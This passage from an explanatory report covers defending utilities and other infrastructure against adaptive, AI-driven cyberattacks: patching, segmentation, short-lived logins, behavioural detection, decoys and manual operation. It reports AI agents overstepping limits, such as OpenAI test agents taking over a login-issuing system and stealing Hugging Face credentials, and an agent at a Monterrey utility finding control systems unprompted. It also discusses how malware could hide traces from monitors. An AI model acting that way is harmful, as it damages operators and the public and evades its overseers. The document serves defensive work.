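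Some systems have to be reachable from the internet, including the firewalls and remote-access gateways that protect the systems behind them. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told security teams to patch these first and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. In June 2026 CISA ordered American federal civilian agencies to fix certain flaws within three days, partly because of AI, as The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports. CISA ranks flaws by whether attackers can reach them from the internet, already exploit them or can automate the exploit, and by how much control the exploit gives.

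Three days is fast by past standards but still leaves time for an attack. Researchers had working exploits within a day of the PaperCut flaws becoming public in August.

Each patch also protects less against an attacker that adapts. If a server has five weaknesses and a conventional worm can exploit only one of them, fixing that one keeps the worm out. An adaptive attacker may be able to exploit any of the five, so an owner who fixes four may only delay it.

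The NCSC advises organisations to install updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The NCSC also wants manufacturers to adopt designs that prevent whole families of flaws or contain the damage from them. Such designs would probably do more against an adaptive attacker than fixing flaws one at a time, but they won't protect the old equipment utilities already own.

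### Why industrial operators patch slowly

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other American departments and agencies, explains why industrial operators can't adopt office security practices unchanged. Installing a patch often means stopping the process the equipment controls. Many operators can't afford a spare system to test the patch on first, and some old devices may fail if security staff scan them for flaws. CISA therefore discourages patching outside planned maintenance periods unless the danger is unusually high.

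Suppose a waterworks can install an untested patch now or wait 30 days for planned maintenance. The patch has a 5% chance of shutting the plant for two days, an average loss of 0.1 days. Waiting avoids that risk, but each day brings a 0.01% chance of an attack that would close the plant for 20 days. The average loss from waiting is 30 × 0.0001 × 20, or 0.06 days, so the operator should wait. If AI triples the daily chance of an attack, that loss rises to 0.18 days, and the operator should patch at once.

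An operator that patches faster without testing better lowers its risk of an attack but raises its risk of an accident. The Associated Press reported that the American director of national intelligence had linked a November 2026 outage on a classified NSA network to urgent patching.

When an operator can't patch a vulnerable device soon, CISA recommends isolating it, monitoring it more closely, restricting what can communicate with it, or using other network equipment to block known attacks on the flaw. If the attacker adapts, restricting connections is safer than blocking known attacks, because a new way of exploiting the flaw can get past the block.

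### Segmentation

Segmentation limits how many machines an intruder can reach from the one it has infected. In a hypothetical office network, each infected machine can reach ten others and infects 30% of them before staff remove it. One infected machine therefore leads to three more, then nine, then 27. If segmentation leaves only three machines within reach, each infection produces an average of 0.9 more and the outbreak shrinks.

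An outbreak may shrink slowly if each infected machine infects an average of 0.9 others. A hundred infected machines would infect another 90, which would infect 81, and about 1,000 machines would have been infected by the time the outbreak ended (100 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). Segmentation therefore works much better if it is in place before the worm has spread.

An adaptive attacker can also raise the 30% chance of infection by trying again. A conventional worm that fails against a machine usually fails again, because the machine lacks the flaw the worm needs, but AI-driven malware can try a different method. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, two attempts give it a 51% chance. Each infection then produces about 1.5 more, and the outbreak grows even though the network is still segmented. A rise to 34% would be enough for it to grow.

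A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent and a second one usually adds less than this. But a network owner who calculates that an outbreak would only just die out has left too little margin. Removing infected machines sooner helps because each copy then has time for fewer attempts. Reducing the number of machines that each infected machine can reach is more dependable, because if it could reach only one other, the outbreak could not grow however good the attacker was.

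Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments for this reason, but they did not measure how much segmentation would have slowed their worm.

CISA regards segmentation as one of the most effective controls for industrial networks, but warns that people can connect segments that should stay separate or set the rules between them too loosely. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, and its international partners advised in July that divisions that exist only in the settings of shared equipment are minimally effective, and that operators should use them only as a temporary measure. The stronger form is physical separation, in which vital systems share no active network equipment with anything else. Where data has to leave the plant, an operator can use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets information flow in only one direction.

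These differences matter more when the attacker can explore the network. An AI agent can check thousands of connections for one careless setting. The agent that attacked the Monterrey water utility found the link between the office and control systems without being told to look for it. A data diode has no setting that would let commands in, but an attacker could still get in another way, such as through an infected memory stick.

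Physical separation is expensive because it requires duplicate equipment and people to run it, and it is impractical for some operators. A power company with hundreds of remote sites, for example, may have to use a telephone company's lines. In that case, the Australian guidance recommends encrypting the traffic and treating the line as hostile.

### Identity checks and short-lived logins

Many networks trust anyone who is already inside, which let NotPetya spread between machines with stolen logins. A "zero trust" network instead checks the person and the device again for every request. In Monterrey, an ordinary login was enough to keep an AI agent out of the server connected to the controls. A second check, such as a code from a phone, would protect such a server even if the attacker had stolen the password.

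CISA found that most industrial networks have no such checks between devices, and that much of the equipment is too old to support them. It strongly recommends sending all remote users through one well-protected computer that checks them for the equipment behind it. This is a reasonable compromise, but an intruder who takes over that computer or gets in behind it faces few further checks.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login remains useful. A login stolen at a random moment will work, on average, for half its full lifetime, which is 45 days for a password that staff change every 90 days and 30 minutes for a login that expires after an hour. The experimental worm spread partly by carrying logins from one machine to another and took about five days to reach half of its test network, so hourly expiry would probably have hampered it.

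Short-lived credentials would hinder a faster attacker less. The AI agents that stole thousands of logins in spring 2026 planned and completed the operation in under six hours, much less than the life of an ordinary password. An intruder that still controls a machine may also be able to steal each new login as it arrives. Short-lived credentials give no protection if the intruder takes over the system that issues them, as OpenAI's test agents did that summer.

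That incident is still some evidence for replacing logins quickly. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the site. If those logins had expired before the agent found them, it would have needed another way in. When OpenAI later told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had also let many of its tests share one login until early July.

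Short-lived access is harder to arrange in a control room, where an engineer who can't log in during an emergency may be unable to prevent an accident. CISA insists on emergency accounts that work when everything else fails, expire quickly and are closely audited. These accounts are an obvious target, but locking operators out would be worse. A common, less expensive arrangement is to let suppliers connect only during agreed maintenance periods.

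### Detection by behaviour

Antivirus products that recognise known code are of limited use against malware that can write new code for each machine. Products that look for suspicious behaviour should do better, because an intruder has to explore the network, use logins and copy files, whatever its code looks like. Guan and colleagues' worm left consistent traces, such as reusing the same logins across machines, because the researchers chose not to hide it. They warn that a later attacker could conceal such traces.

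Failed attacks can also reveal an attacker. The worm made roughly 29 failed attempts to take over machines in an average week-long run. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each one, they would have had a 77% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>29</sup>). If the worm hid its activity well enough to cut the 5% to 1%, the chance of noticing at least one would fall to 25%. Better concealment could therefore greatly weaken this defence even if the worm got no better at breaking in.

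False alarms are the main drawback. A network that records a million events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 1,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours a day. Staff under that pressure start ignoring alarms or narrowing what triggers them, both of which help a patient intruder go unnoticed.

Hugging Face reduced this burden by having a language model sort its alerts. But even an accurate alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff, for example, let their test continue after the June alert.

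Industrial equipment is harder to monitor in some ways. Many devices keep few records, and installing monitoring software on them can require long testing or affect the warranty. CISA suggests monitoring the network from outside the devices instead, particularly where the plant connects to the office. However, such monitors may not detect the misuse of a remote connection until the intruder starts sending harmful commands.

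The regularity of industrial work gives defenders some advantage. A controller may send the same few kinds of message for years, so an unfamiliar command stands out. Defenders can compare traffic with its usual pattern or with a written list of what the equipment is supposed to do. An attacker might imitate usual traffic, but it would have more trouble opening a valve that must stay closed according to the list, if defenders enforce the list on a system the attacker can't alter.

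### Decoys

A decoy is a machine, file or login with no real use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Decoys therefore produce few false alarms, and they can catch attacks that use methods nobody has seen before. If one in 10 machines on a network is a decoy and an intruder chooses machines at random, the intruder has a 65% chance of touching at least one decoy in its first 10 choices and an 88% chance in its first 20.

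There is some reason to think AI agents would fall for decoys. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes inferred flaws that did not exist, and it queried its model hundreds of times for each target, so a convincing decoy could waste hours. The agent in Monterrey singled out a server because it looked important, and a good decoy is designed to look important. But Guan and colleagues put a real weakness on every machine in their test network, so their experiment did not measure how well decoys would work.

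An adaptive attacker might also learn to recognise decoys and share what it learned with its other copies. Defenders would then have to keep changing the decoys, which would cost more than setting them up once. A realistic imitation of a pumping station costs much more than an unused login that raises an alarm. Decoys can also mislead defenders. Hugging Face had to separate the real effects of the July intrusion from decoy activity before it knew what the agents had done.

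### Combining independent defences

OpenAI concluded from the incident that familiar measures, such as segmentation and strong identity checks, remain vital, but it recommends using several independent controls rather than relying on any single one. If three controls each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That protection is lost if an attacker steals one administrator login that can switch off all three.

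This means the independence of an organisation's defences matters more than the number of security products it buys. Independence is hard to achieve, because companies like to manage everything from one place, and an AI agent that explores patiently is well suited to finding what their defences have in common. OpenAI also recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to test whether their defences still work, since a harmless-looking change can open a gap. That seems wise for a large technology company, but a small water utility would struggle to fix what the agents found, and testing on a live control network could cause an outage.

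### Running a plant by hand

For utilities, the most dependable protection against a long outage is being able to run the plant without the computers that an attacker might control. However well AI adapts to new software, it can't use a network to turn a valve that has only a handwheel. After cyberattacks in Ukraine, staff restored power by hand within about six hours in 2015 and in little more than an hour in 2016. Dubber and Lazar, who expect far worse attacks, want governments to pay for non-digital backups.

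CISA's CI Fortify programme now asks operators to prepare for losing their connections altogether. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026). TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months. CISA also asks them to assume that the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the plant.

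The July guidance from Australia gives a plan for an imaginary electricity company, which cuts connections in stages as the danger grows:

1. Stop staff who work remotely from connecting to the control systems.
2. Stop remote connections from the company's own offices.
3. Cut every link between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links between control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

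The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only a few can miss something they depend on. For example, the control room may get its clock time or passwords from an office server. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water utilities, advises keeping a printed copy of the plan, which a company will need if it can't use its computers.

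Isolation has its own risks. Isolated systems stop receiving patches, and outside experts can no longer monitor them. Staff start carrying data in on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the machines that check the sticks may be out of date too. An operator that isolates itself too early also loses services it needs, much as NHS trusts did when they disconnected in 2017.

Manual operation takes many more people than remote control. If a water company has 200 pumping stations that each need two visits a day, and a crew can make ten visits a day, it needs 40 crews. A company that normally runs the stations from one control room won't have that many. It can manage with fewer crews by deciding beforehand which customers matter most. The Australian guidance tells operators to set a minimum level of service for hospitals, military sites and others that can't go without it.

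Offline backups protect against an attacker that destroys data, because malware can't alter a copy that isn't connected to anything. They are less reliable against an attacker that has been inside the network for a long time. If an intruder arrived 60 days ago and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every backup may contain the intruder's changes. Keeping some much older copies, along with the original software and settings for each controller, solves most of this problem at modest cost. Staff also have to practise restoring from the backups, or they may find out during an emergency that one is incomplete.

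### How defenders use AI

The best measurements of AI as a defensive tool come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in real software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. The results are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

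| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

Some early reports gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11.

All 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, as CyberScoop reported, although they had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Operating systems and industrial devices rely heavily on C, so the systems were weak where infrastructure most needed help. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, reports that the teams made real technical advances but that some limitations remain open.

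DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, that is the cost of any successful result, including a report that merely confirmed a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. One team working alone might have spent less, since all seven worked on the same software. Either way, the cost is low for patching a serious flaw in a program that millions of people use.

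By March 2026 the finalists had used their tools outside the contest to find 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third, said that AI could do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Theori sells such assessments, but the 83 flaws give his claim some support.

Getting utilities to use the tools has been harder. When Cybersecurity Dive spoke to Nighswander in spring 2026, Theori had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations. Others did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, thought their own staff were sufficient, or could not get permission. The tools also work less well on industrial devices whose makers supply only machine code, which is harder for a language model to read than source code. The best progress so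 far has been in medical devices, where another finalist, Trail of Bits, has worked with the American health department.

AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI kept Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the general public while software makers used them to find and fix flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Early access helps most with flaws that the maker can repair before attackers get a similar model. It does little for unsupported equipment, and attackers can use each resulting patch to locate the flaw it fixed. Google's exploit_agent case showed that attackers can already automate that step.

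Someone also has to decide which organisations count as defenders. After hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives security workers access to less restricted models, according to *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, an account by the security vendor Vectra AI. An organisation is better off applying before it needs help. For its analysis, Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, and running it in-house kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company. Hugging Face still said the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

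Cyber agencies are more cautious about AI inside control systems. A model that can close a valve is much more dangerous than one that sorts alerts in the office. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published in December 2025, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The models can invent facts, and their false alarms can distract operators or stop a plant unnecessarily. Operators who rely on AI may also lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and manual operation is the protection that an adaptive attacker can do least about.

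### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Defenders have several advantages that AI could strengthen. Software makers can read their own code and test a repair before attackers know about the flaw, and one good patch can protect millions of machines. Defenders also choose the network's layout, which an intruder has to discover. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, in their joint warning *The AI shift in cyber risk* (June 2026), expected AI to improve defence "over time" but wrote that it was already increasing the speed and scale of threats.

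Defenders hope that AI will eventually remove flaws faster than programmers create them. If a product has 1,000 undiscovered flaws and its makers fix 400 a year while adding 100 in new code, it would have 700 after one year and 400 after two. If programmers use AI to write so much code that they add 500 flaws a year, the total would rise. Improvement therefore depends on how carefully companies write new software as well as how well they find flaws in existing code.

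Neither attackers nor defenders have a clear lead in recent figures. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. That is a yearly rate of about 210, up about two-thirds from 127 in 2025. The number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled over the same eight months. Discovery has therefore grown at least as fast as exploitation, which is mildly encouraging, but the two increases cover different periods and a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been repaired.

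Evidence from companies is less encouraging. Firms told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that they could not respond to vulnerabilities as fast as people were finding them (*Frontier AI cyber resilience*). Many of these regulated firms have substantial security budgets, so a regional hospital or water company is likely to be further behind.

AI has sped up finding flaws and writing patches more than it has sped up installing them. If it cuts the time to write a patch from ten days to an hour, defenders gain almost ten days against anyone already exploiting the flaw. But once the maker releases the patch, attackers can study it, and an operator that waits 30 days for maintenance is exposed to them for just as long as before. That operator may even be worse off, because faster patch-writing will leave it with more patches waiting at any one time.

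Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the organisation. A large cloud company can find a flaw in its own software, repair it and update its own machines within hours, so AI may well leave it safer. A water utility has to wait for a manufacturer to write the patch, a contractor to install it and a quiet week when it can stop the pumps. AI probably helps attackers more than it helps the utility for now, and segmentation and manual control will protect the utility sooner than better patching can.
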